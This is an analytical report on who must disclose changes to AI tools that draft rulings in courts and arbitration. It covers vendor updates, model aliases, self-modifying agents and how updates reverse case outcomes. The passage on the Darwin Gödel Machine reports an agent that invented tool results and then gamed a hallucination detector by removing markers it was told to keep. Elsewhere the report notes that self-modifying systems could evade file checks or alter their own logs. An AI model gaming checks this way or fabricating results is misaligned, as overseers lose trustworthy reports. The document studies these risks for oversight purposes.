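# Disclosure duties when AI systems used in courts change their own capabilities

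## What AI systems do in courts, and who answers for them

Courts and arbitration bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to research law, summarise filings and draft rulings, and one large arbitration body uses it to propose the decision itself. An adjudicative AI system helps a court, tribunal or arbitrator find facts, apply law or draft a decision, or proposes the decision. These systems usually change after a court installs them. The companies behind them issue updates, and some systems can alter their own memory, instructions or code. Disclosure duties determine who must tell the parties, the court or the public about such changes.

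Suppose a California judge uses a drafting tool on a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a civil case without a trial. In June the tool processes both sides' papers and drafts a ruling denying the motion. In December a research attorney runs the same papers through the tool, under the same product name, and it drafts a ruling granting the motion. The company had replaced part of the software in September, and nobody told the parties. Such a draft can become a binding order in few steps. According to the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Civil & Probate Tentative Rulings*, a tentative ruling (a provisional ruling the judge may issue before a hearing) becomes that court's order without a hearing unless a party contests it.

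The two drafts do not prove that the September update made the difference. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, points out that a generative system samples its answers from a probability distribution, so identical prompts can produce different results even when the system has not changed. The difference could therefore be due to the update or to chance, and the party that lost in December cannot begin to work out which without knowing that an update took place.

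### From legal research to draft rulings

So far, judges have mostly used AI for tasks far removed from proposing outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 US federal judges, randomly sampled from a population of 1,738, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Far fewer used AI to "inform decisions" (4.5%), to draft documents that go on the case file, such as orders and opinions (1.8%), or to "make decisions" (1.8%).

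Since 110 judges answered that question, 1.8% is two people. The answer option was "make decisions", which could cover anything from adopting a proposed outcome to settling a point of scheduling. Other answers suggest that the survey's counts are imprecise. Fifteen judges who said they do not use AI in their work had already named a tool they use at least rarely, and some respondents did not know whether their staff used AI. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report use by others in their chambers than to over-report it. The survey is good evidence that research is the main use of AI among federal judges and that drafting is uncommon, but weak evidence on how many judges let AI influence outcomes.

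The stage at which a judge uses an AI tool probably matters as much as the task. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he has a tool build a timeline from the filings, may ask it for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, and sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the case. A draft produced at that point is less likely to affect the result than one produced while the judge is still undecided. Summaries come early, though, and a summary that omits the one damaging passage in a deposition can do more harm than a badly worded order.

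Risk scores belong near draft rulings on this scale, although they are a number or category with no legal reasoning. A risk assessment tool uses data about past cases to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and the judge weighs that estimate. Ferrari and colleagues class tools that work from historical patterns as predictive AI, as distinct from generative AI, which composes new text. They trace some of the caution of American courts to early experience with risk assessment. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, an investigation by the news organisation CalMatters, cites an analysis which found that COMPAS, a well-known risk assessment tool, was more likely to label Black people as future offenders than white people with similar records. Brazil has gone further, and its rules for courts prohibit using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits.

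### The Los Angeles pilot

The clearest American example of a court testing AI-drafted rulings is the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which in February 2026 began a pilot of Learned Hand, a tool from a company of the same name, with six civil judges and their research attorneys. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the tool condenses hundreds of pages of motions, can work from samples of a judge's own writing and can draft a tentative ruling, which the judge must review and edit before adopting. The contract costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027. The company says its "Deep Verify" process checks each sentence of a draft order against the authorities it cites, and that judges can follow links to the sources. It also says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May 2026 it had published no results.

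A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months if not years from implementing a tool of this type. But the contract allows tests on live cases, LAist reports, and neither the Los Angeles court nor the Riverside County court, which is also testing the tool, would say whether parties know when it is being tested on their cases. Riverside's pilot is smaller. Seven attorneys there have access, mainly to prepare research memos, and the court says they do not use the tool for tentative rulings. The Los Angeles contract also allows the tool to be used on criminal motions to suppress evidence and motions from convicted people seeking relief, but the court has not extended it to criminal cases.

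The pilot's critics mainly worry about anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgment towards it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that even a human clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot made the same point about AI drafts. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect in this pilot, so it remains an informed worry. Judges who read each draft with complete independence would catch any wrong proposal that an update to the tool introduced. But if drafts anchor judges, a September update could affect a December ruling even though the judge reviewed and edited the draft as the court requires.

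### An arbitrator's draft award

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, has gone furthest. Its AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and only if both sides opt in. The association's *AI Arbitration Explained* announces plans to extend it to other kinds of case.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process that begins with the parties filing their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and each party corrects or confirms the summary of its own case. The system then produces an overview of the dispute with a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties can comment. Next, it summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback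 and drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the final award. The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they cannot tell how much of the award the arbitrator changed.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the parties consent to have the system "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises, validates and finalises. The association insists that the system does not decide cases on its own, but "decision" is a stronger word than its publicity uses. The system also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, so a change in the software could affect both what the draft decision proposes and who checks it.

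The edition of the rules in effect on the day of filing governs the case, and the association keeps older editions in an archive. Wording can differ between editions. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), which took effect the previous November, lacked the words "revising as needed" in the consent clause, although both editions let the arbitrator rewrite any part of the draft. Neither edition fixes the version of the AI system that will handle a case or requires anyone to tell the parties if it changes between filing and award, so a builder who files a claim has no right under the rules to learn which system will draft the award.

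### Whether any court lets a system decide alone

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, whereas a court exercises the power of the state. There are no current reports of an American court, state or federal, letting an AI system decide a case without a human judge. Wu found no suggestion from courts or their vendors that AI should take over the judge's role. Some judges have put this limit in writing. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*, one Illinois judge's standing order says that decisions are "never delegated to AI".

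In the Nevada lawsuit *Phillips v. Parlade*, the plaintiff claimed that a state judge had handed her entire ruling to AI, but the federal court dismissed the case on grounds of judicial immunity without determining whether the judge had used AI at all. Ferrari and colleagues describe a national system in China that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. They also mention regional "robojudges", but that label does not establish whether any judgment is issued without a human judge involved.

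### Model, system and version

Once something changes, it matters whether we mean a model, a system or a version, though press reports tend to speak only of "the AI". A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the product around it, including its instructions, data sources, search tools and filters. Learned Hand, for example, is a system that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A version is one fixed combination of all these parts. If Learned Hand's developer replaced one of those models with a newer one, or rewrote the instructions for tentative rulings, the court would be using a new version even though the name and login page had stayed the same.

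The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its authority. In Los Angeles the provider is Learned Hand and the deployer is the Superior Court; the three model companies supply Learned Hand. The American Arbitration Association is both provider and deployer, since it offers the AI Arbitrator under its own name and runs cases with it. The labels fit less well when a judge uses a general chatbot on her own initiative, because it may be hard to identify any institution that chose the tool, let alone the version. In the federal survey, 28.6% of judges reported some use of ChatGPT in their work, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI use in their chambers.

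A change in capability also differs from a change in behaviour. In an age discrimination case, for example, a manager might remark on page 640 of a 900-page deposition transcript that the company needs "younger energy". If the June version of a tool misses the remark because it cannot process a transcript that long, and the December version can and finds it, the tool has gained a capability. If both versions find the remark, but the June version usually describes it as ambiguous and the December version usually describes it as evidence of discrimination, the tool's behaviour has changed but its capabilities have not. This second kind of change may harm the employer more. Capability can also change without a change in behaviour. A tool may gain the ability to analyse an entire case file while its instructions still confine it to summaries, and the court would see no difference until someone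 altered the instructions.

### Who can owe a duty to disclose

Whether an AI must disclose that it has changed is both a legal and a technical question, and the answers differ. An AI system has no legal duties. It cannot breach an obligation, pay a fine or appear before a disciplinary panel, so any duty must fall on a provider, a court, a judge or an arbitrator. Existing arrangements already make a human responsible for the decision itself. Karin Schwartz, a California judge who favours an open debate about these tools, argues in *Beyond chatbots* (Schwartz, 2026) that every final judicial decision must remain a human judge's responsibility. Her term "adjudicative AI" is narrower than the category defined above because it excludes ordinary research tools. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* likewise makes the human arbitrator responsible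 for catching the system's errors before the award is issued.

Someone can be responsible for a decision without being liable for it. The arbitration rules bar claims against the association and the arbitrator over anything connected with a case, and the parties agree not to call either to testify about it. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, immunity would have protected the judge even if the allegation were true, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. The plaintiff could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. But a party who does not know that the drafting tool changed in September will not raise the change on appeal.

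The people who answer for a ruling are also poorly placed to know when the software has changed. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who chairs a judicial technology committee and is testing Learned Hand herself, told CalMatters that she had only recently learned that the tool might move beyond civil cases. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. A judge who can miss a tool's planned scope can easily miss a revised instruction inside it. Learned Hand would know about its own revisions, but it may depend on another company to tell it about changes inside a model it rents from that company. The arbitration rules require the human arbitrator to keep disclosing anything that might cast doubt on his or her impartiality, such as a financial interest or a past relationship with a party. Arbitrators can search their own memories for such conflicts, but they have no comparable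 way to discover that the software behind the draft award has changed.

A provider can build a system to report its own changes, such as by printing a version number on every draft or adding a dated entry to a log whenever the system rewrites its stored instructions. This does not require treating the software as a legal person. A law or procurement contract could require the provider to build the function and the court to pass the information on to the parties. The duty would then stay with people and institutions, while the system would supply the facts they lack. Such a report is only as reliable as the component that writes it, and a system that can rewrite its own instructions might also be able to alter the log.

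## How a system changes after a court starts using it

A log of changes helps a court only if it covers the parts that change, and many of those parts are outside the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after deployment into model, system and surface layers. The surface layer covers differences between the ways of reaching a product, such as a company's chatbot and its API (application programming interface, which other programs use to send requests to a model).

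*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), also separates model changes from system changes. It treats safeguards as a separate category and adds organisational changes, such as a new arrangement for human oversight. Courts need that last category because testing the software would not reveal a change in human oversight.

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and nobody discloses it publicly. An undisclosed change to a filter qualifies even if the model stays the same.

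### From the weights to the human reviewer

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. The company that supplies the model usually initiates changes to them. It may train the model further or quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. In an example from CERRE, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model beneath a hiring tool with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. A new model name often indicates a newly trained model, but quantisation can leave the name unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI and Groq both hosted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI stated the precision it used.

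The system's instructions are standing text that the product attaches to each request, and a vendor can rewrite them without retraining anything. Replacing "set out the evidence on both sides" with "begin with whether the moving party has met its burden" could change every summary judgment draft, and only the vendor's own records might show the edit. Courts can start such changes too. CERRE describes a personnel department that uses vendor-provided settings to lower a shortlist cut-off, which may change the tool's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. A Los Angeles judge who gives Learned Hand new samples of her writing also changes what it drafts, without the vendor's help.

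A system that uses retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the collection's publisher changes the system whenever it adds or withdraws a decision. Some of these changes should affect outcomes. If an appellate court redefines age discrimination in October, a draft written in December should differ from one written in June. A draft's citations show part of what the search returned, but not the cases that a revised search no longer finds.

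Tools let a model do more than write text, such as search the web or calculate a filing deadline. The vendor normally adds them, and a new tool can make the system more capable without changing the model's weights. The tool leaves a trace only if the vendor logs each use.

Routing determines which model handles a request. Learned Hand uses models from three companies, so its developer needs a way to divide work among them. A vendor could start sending short motions to a cheaper model, and neither the judge nor the parties would see any difference on the screen. No provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed routing in its API's responses. Judges who use a chatbot directly know even less, since no company in the sample that ran both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version served the chatbot.

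Filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. A vendor could therefore change how a court's tool behaves by moving it from one service to the other, even if the model stays the same. In a criminal case, a stricter filter might block graphic testimony. The research attorney would be alerted by a refusal message, but would get no warning if the tool left the testimony out of a summary.

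Human review is the part of the system that the court controls. If the court halves the time research attorneys have to check a draft, more errors will probably survive, even though the software hasn't changed. The record of that change is an internal policy or a staffing schedule, unless the institution publishes its rules, as the American Arbitration Association does.

Public descriptions of Learned Hand's rented models, source links, checking step and writing samples show where the tool could change, but not whether it has changed since February.

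### When neither the court nor its vendor does anything

A tool can also behave differently because something it depends on has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses those ratings to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer data, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its developer validated it against the old ratings. The AI Arbitrator also works in a series of steps, so a better summariser could disrupt a later step that the designers had tuned to the old summaries.

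A more routine cause is the way programs request a rented model by name. Some names identify one fixed model, known as a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the supplier can point at a new model without changing the name. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the history of one alias, deepseek-chat, in its *Change Log* (2026). A dash marks an entry that gives no specific change for this alias.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Change the company reported |
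|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Instruction-following score up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics score (MATH) up from 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger with the company's coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics score (MATH-500) up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | – |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics score (AIME) up from 39.6 to 59.4 |
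| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | – |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | – |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | – |

A tool that called deepseek-chat on 20, 25 and 30 September 2025 would have used three different models. The jumps in mathematics scores, which DeepSeek reported itself, suggest capability gains. The Terminus update was closer to a change in behaviour, since DeepSeek said the update kept the model's original capabilities and addressed users' complaints. DeepSeek published all these changes, so none was silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. But to use the log, a litigant would first have to learn that the tool relied on DeepSeek and which model name it called.

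DeepSeek scheduled the model name deepseek-chat to end on 24 July 2026. On 31 July, the company put a retrained model behind the newer name deepseek-v4-flash, even though the version number in that name makes it look more stable. In September it retired the retrained model and temporarily routed the same name to V4.1 Flash.

Two of Learned Hand's three named suppliers, Google and Anthropic, use aliases, as does DeepSeek, which is not among the three. According to documentation quoted by Abraham and Bucknall, Google's auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic's aliases "update over time". If Learned Hand calls models by alias, a supplier can replace the model used for a tentative ruling without any action by the vendor or the court. A vendor can avoid this by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias.

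Even a snapshot is available only until the supplier shuts it down. After that, it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot from August 2025, on 11 December 2026, according to a company table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. If the Los Angeles pilot had used that snapshot from its first day in February, Learned Hand would have to replace it before the contract ends in early 2027.

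OpenAI promises to notify affected customers of a model's retirement by email and in its documentation, as Anthropic does in *Model deprecations*. Here the customer is the vendor, so the court learns of a retirement only if the vendor passes the notice on. The notice can be short. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Haiku 3, and it did so 60 days later. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's cloud service listed the same model until September. A model's last day can therefore depend on where the vendor rents it.

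Suppliers have practical reasons for retiring models. *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, reproduces an email to customers in which OpenAI cited reliability and simpler model selection. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. The company acknowledges that retirement limits research and has committed to preserving the weights.

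That commitment would only partly help a party who appeals the December ruling a year later. The supplier would have to agree to run the old model, and the vendor would have to supply the instructions and sources in use on the day of the draft. Open-weight models give a court more control because anyone can download the weights, so the court could keep its own copy and would not need to ask a hosting company for it. When the hosting company Baseten withdrew an older DeepSeek model from its standard service, it invited customers who wanted the previous weights to get in touch, according to its *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)*.

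### Memory, instructions and tools that a system writes for itself

So far a person or company has chosen each change, even if the court has never dealt with them. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own later behaviour without a person choosing that particular change.

Stored memory is the mildest form of self-modification. Suppose a research attorney deletes the paragraph on damages from three drafts in a row, and the tool saves a note that this judge does not want damages discussed at summary judgment. Nobody asked for the note, and it will affect the next draft. If the attorney had typed the same words into a settings page, it would not be self-modification, because she would have chosen the change. Likewise, a tool that collects writing samples from a judge's edits is modifying itself, unlike one that uses samples she picked. The saved notes can be plain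 text, so a court could read them if the provider kept a history, including deleted entries.

Rewritten instructions can have a wider effect because they may apply to every case. After many attorneys shorten its drafts, a tool might add a rule that the facts must fit on one page. It could then leave out a manager's remark about "younger energy" on page 640 of a deposition, even in drafts for judges who had never shortened one.

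A system can also write new tools and save them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), describes a programming agent called Live-SWE-Agent that changes the software around its model, especially its own tools, while it works. A system that discards such a tool at the end of a task has not modified itself in the lasting sense used here. But if a court's system kept a small program for extracting dates from depositions, any error in it would recur in later timelines until someone found it.

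### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much a system can gain by changing its code alone. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

The experiment started with one simple programming agent built around a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

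After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Choosing the best of many agents on the same problems can inflate that agent's score. But the agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, so much of the improvement seems to be real.

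The successful changes were ordinary ones: the agent gained a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine for making several attempts and having a model select the best. The model's weights stayed the same, so a rule that required disclosure only when the model changed would miss a gain of 30 percentage points.

Improving more in one area can also mean improving less in another. When Zhang and colleagues developed an agent mainly on Python problems, it did slightly better in Python but worse in other languages than an agent developed on all of them. It still far outperformed the starting agent. A court tool that improved itself on contract disputes might likewise fall behind on employment cases, and an average score would not show this.

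A more troubling side effect appeared when Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing tool results. The underlying model sometimes wrote out the results of a software test it had never run. To catch this, the researchers' code recorded special markers whenever an agent used a tool, and a detector searched the model's own text for imitations of them. After two modifications, one agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. This left the detector with nothing to find but did not fix the original fault. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible.

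The archive kept every change to the code, so the researchers could see which lines the agent had removed. A court tool that modified itself to reduce the number of citations a checker flagged could fail in the same way, by changing how it marked citations instead of citing more accurately.

### A model that chooses its own training

Changes to weights are harder to inspect than changes to code, because they consist of numbers with no readable meaning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model writes its own training material. The model receives a passage and lists its implications. These statements form a "self-edit" (SE), which a standard training procedure uses to turn the current weights, θ, into new weights, θ′:

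θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example text. The researchers then question the updated model about the passage without showing it the text. An outer loop improves the self-edits. The model writes five for each passage, the researchers identify the one that helps most, and further training makes the model more likely to write edits like it.

A model with about 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding the implications it had written from the passage raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger and stronger model, gave 46.3%. The smaller model had therefore become about as good as GPT-4.1 at writing its own training material, although it still got more than half the questions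 wrong.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose training settings for abstract grid puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it, or 29 of 40 attempts (five on each of eight puzzles). The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

Zweiger and colleagues then updated the model on one passage after another and retested it on the earlier ones. Its performance on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. This decline is known as catastrophic forgetting. A court tool updated in this way on each new appellate decision might answer questions about this month's ruling correctly but become less reliable on one from last year. If the provider saved the self-edits, a court could read what the tool was trained on, but it would still have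 to test the tool to find out what it could no longer answer reliably.

People kept considerable control over SEAL because they supplied the passages, questions and training procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that updates a system, including the software around the model. Both studies limited self-edits to training data and training settings because the wider range of edits is hard to build and evaluate.

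Some other recent systems can change more of their own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not alter the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can modify even the procedure for making modifications. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, a technique for altering a program while it runs. This can leave the stored files unchanged, so an inspector who compared only the files might find no difference.

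The experiments with SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine show that self-modification of code and weights can work on programming problems, short passages and puzzles. None of them involved a court. Before signing a contract, a court could ask the provider whether it has built either system into its tool for judges.

### Changing itself or building a successor

A court should also ask where the modification takes place. Suppose Learned Hand ran something like the Darwin Gödel Machine in its own laboratory, picked the best agent and installed it in Los Angeles in September. AI would have written the new code, but a person would have chosen to release it. For the court, this would be an ordinary vendor update, with a release date and someone to question. If the same process ran inside the court's own installation, the tool could change between two motions heard the same morning without anyone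 at the company knowing.

A single run on SWE-bench took Zhang and colleagues about two weeks, and they did not deploy the resulting agents in real development work. Zweiger and colleagues also suggest a variant of SEAL in which a "teacher" model writes the training material for a separate "student". A company could use that arrangement to build its next model while the one in court stayed the same. A litigant who wanted to know which system drafted a ruling could then ask for a fixed version, even if AI had done most of the work of building it.

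## How a new version changes the outcome of cases

To find out whether an update affected a ruling, a litigant who has both versions of the court's tool could give them the same case and compare the answers. Researchers have run similar tests, mostly on general-purpose models rather than the products that courts buy. Their results suggest that a new model can reverse many outcomes, and that an unchanged model can also contradict its earlier answer to the same case.

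### Models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges. The case was a simulated appeal in a war crimes prosecution. According to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-4o received the facts, legal materials and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court. The experiment varied how sympathetically the papers portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges.

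Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge by changing its prompt, but failed. This suggests that its treatment of precedent came from the model and not from the instructions. If so, a vendor that replaced the model might change that treatment unintentionally.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested newer models on the more routine question of which state's law governs a lawsuit over a car accident. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had put the same problem to 61 federal judges. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the experiment varied which party seemed more sympathetic, where the accident happened and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's more flexible standard applies the law of the state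 with the most significant relationship to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

Computertrends gives these results:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
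| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

Outcome churn is the share of identical cases that two versions decide differently. GPT-5 followed the law every time, so if both models received the same cases, it disagreed with GPT-4.1 wherever GPT-4.1 departed from the law. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would then change half the outcomes. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro would change 8%.

GPT-4.1 could have scored 50% without guessing if it always applied the law of the place of the accident. It would then be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case where the parties shared a home in another state. An update that corrected this error would reverse the results in those South Dakota cases without changing the Wyoming ones.

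It is less clear that following the law every time makes a model a better judge. A standard gives judges some discretion, and some of the 48% of human decisions counted as departures from the law may have been deliberate attempts to avoid an unjust result. Posner himself asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The same report describes AI models as applying the rules "with complete consistency and without mistake", but only two of the seven models in the table did so. Newer models' training data may also include discussions of the original experiment, which would make the problem easier for them.

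More recent models still differ in the kind of mistake they make. *Silicon Formalism* measured only departures from the law, but the benchmark *JusticeAxis* (October 2026) separates rigid rule-following from discretion with no legal grounding. Claude Sonnet 5's judgments came closest to the benchmark's preferred answer in 84.4% of cases, to the rigid answer in 11.7% and to the ungrounded answer in 3.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgments came closest to the rigid answer equally often, but to the ungrounded answer in 21.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 came closest to the preferred answer most often, in 93.8% of cases.

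These are rival models, not successive versions of one model, but a vendor like Learned Hand can replace one company's model with another's in a routine update. Rizner, who works for the legal technology company Filevine, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment" in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. If he is right, the vendor exercises that judgment again each time it changes the model.

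### The same model, asked twice

Versions are harder to compare if each one gives more than one answer to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph for each side's strongest arguments. They also had o1 change the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the training data of the models under test. They then asked each of three models 20 times, in identical words, which party should win each case.

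One test used dated snapshots of the models and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. Claude 3.5 still gave mixed answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A court that pins its tool to a snapshot can therefore rule out some updates but still get different answers to the same question.

Because the models are proprietary, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest causes. For instance, computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of additions can vary between runs or servers. The resulting small differences in rounding could change one word of the analysis and eventually the conclusion.

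A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to the arguments. All three models gave mixed answers to a question about a restriction on commercial speech. Such a restriction is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary, and the models concluded in some runs that it met this test and in others that it did not. A judge reading one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that another run might favour the other party.

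These percentages are out of date because the models are from 2024. The researchers also deliberately chose appeals that had divided the judges, and an unopposed motion to extend a deadline should produce far less disagreement. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that the task requires a model to weigh all the issues in a case rather than answer one focused question of interpretation. That makes the task more like deciding a motion, but the issue on which two answers diverged is harder to find.

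### Gains, losses and unchanged averages

Most tests of legal AI report a single score for each model. In October 2023, the law firm Linklaters asked four models questions about English law, and the best, Google's Bard, scored 4.4 out of 10. Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* reports a later round, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4. These results, now dated, show improvement on average, but a litigant needs to know whether the newer model still correctly answers the questions that the older one got right.

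Suppose a court tests two versions of a tool on 1,000 motions that can only be granted or denied, using a reliable answer key. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 860.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The new version gains 100 cases and loses 40, and two short calculations give different views of the update:

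change in accuracy = (100 − 40) / 1,000 = 6 percentage points

outcome churn = (100 + 40) / 1,000 = 14%

A vendor could truthfully advertise a six-point improvement, but the new version changes the outcome of 140 motions, and in 40 of them the party that should have won now loses.

If the new version had gained 70 cases and lost 70, its accuracy would remain 80% and the vendor could truthfully report no change. But 140 motions would still come out differently. The tool could even grant 140 more motions than before, if the 70 gains were motions that the old version wrongly denied and the 70 losses were motions that the new version wrongly grants.

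Real models can differ this much while scoring almost the same. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, GPT-4o agreed with the court's decision 53.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 agreed 52.9% of the time, yet the two models disagreed with each other in about 21% of comparisons. Agreement with the court is only a rough measure of correctness, because the judges had split and had seen the full record, while the models saw a five-paragraph summary.

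Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranks models by their average score on legal reasoning tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 77.73%, and V4 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026, scored 77.71%. Each model was wrong on about 22% of the test, but the averages don't measure how much those errors overlap. Almost nothing changed for a user if both models failed on the same questions, but if they failed on entirely different ones, one model was right and the other wrong on about 45% of the test.

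### The noise floor

Some of the 140 changed motions might have come out differently without any update. Suppose the old version gives its usual answer to each motion 95% of the time and the opposite answer, its minority answer, 5% of the time. Two runs disagree if the first gives the minority answer and the second the usual one, or the other way round:

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 9.5%

This is the noise floor, the level of disagreement to expect between two runs of the same version. In a test of 1,000 motions, the two runs would disagree on about 95. Only disagreement above that level is evidence of a change, and chance alone can push disagreement above it in a small test.

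Nor can the court simply subtract 95 from 140 and conclude that the update reversed the usual answer in 45 motions. Let *c* be the share of motions in which it did, and suppose the new version is as noisy as the old one. Two runs disagree in 90.5% of those motions and in 9.5% of the rest, so:

0.905*c* + 0.095(1 − *c*) = 0.14

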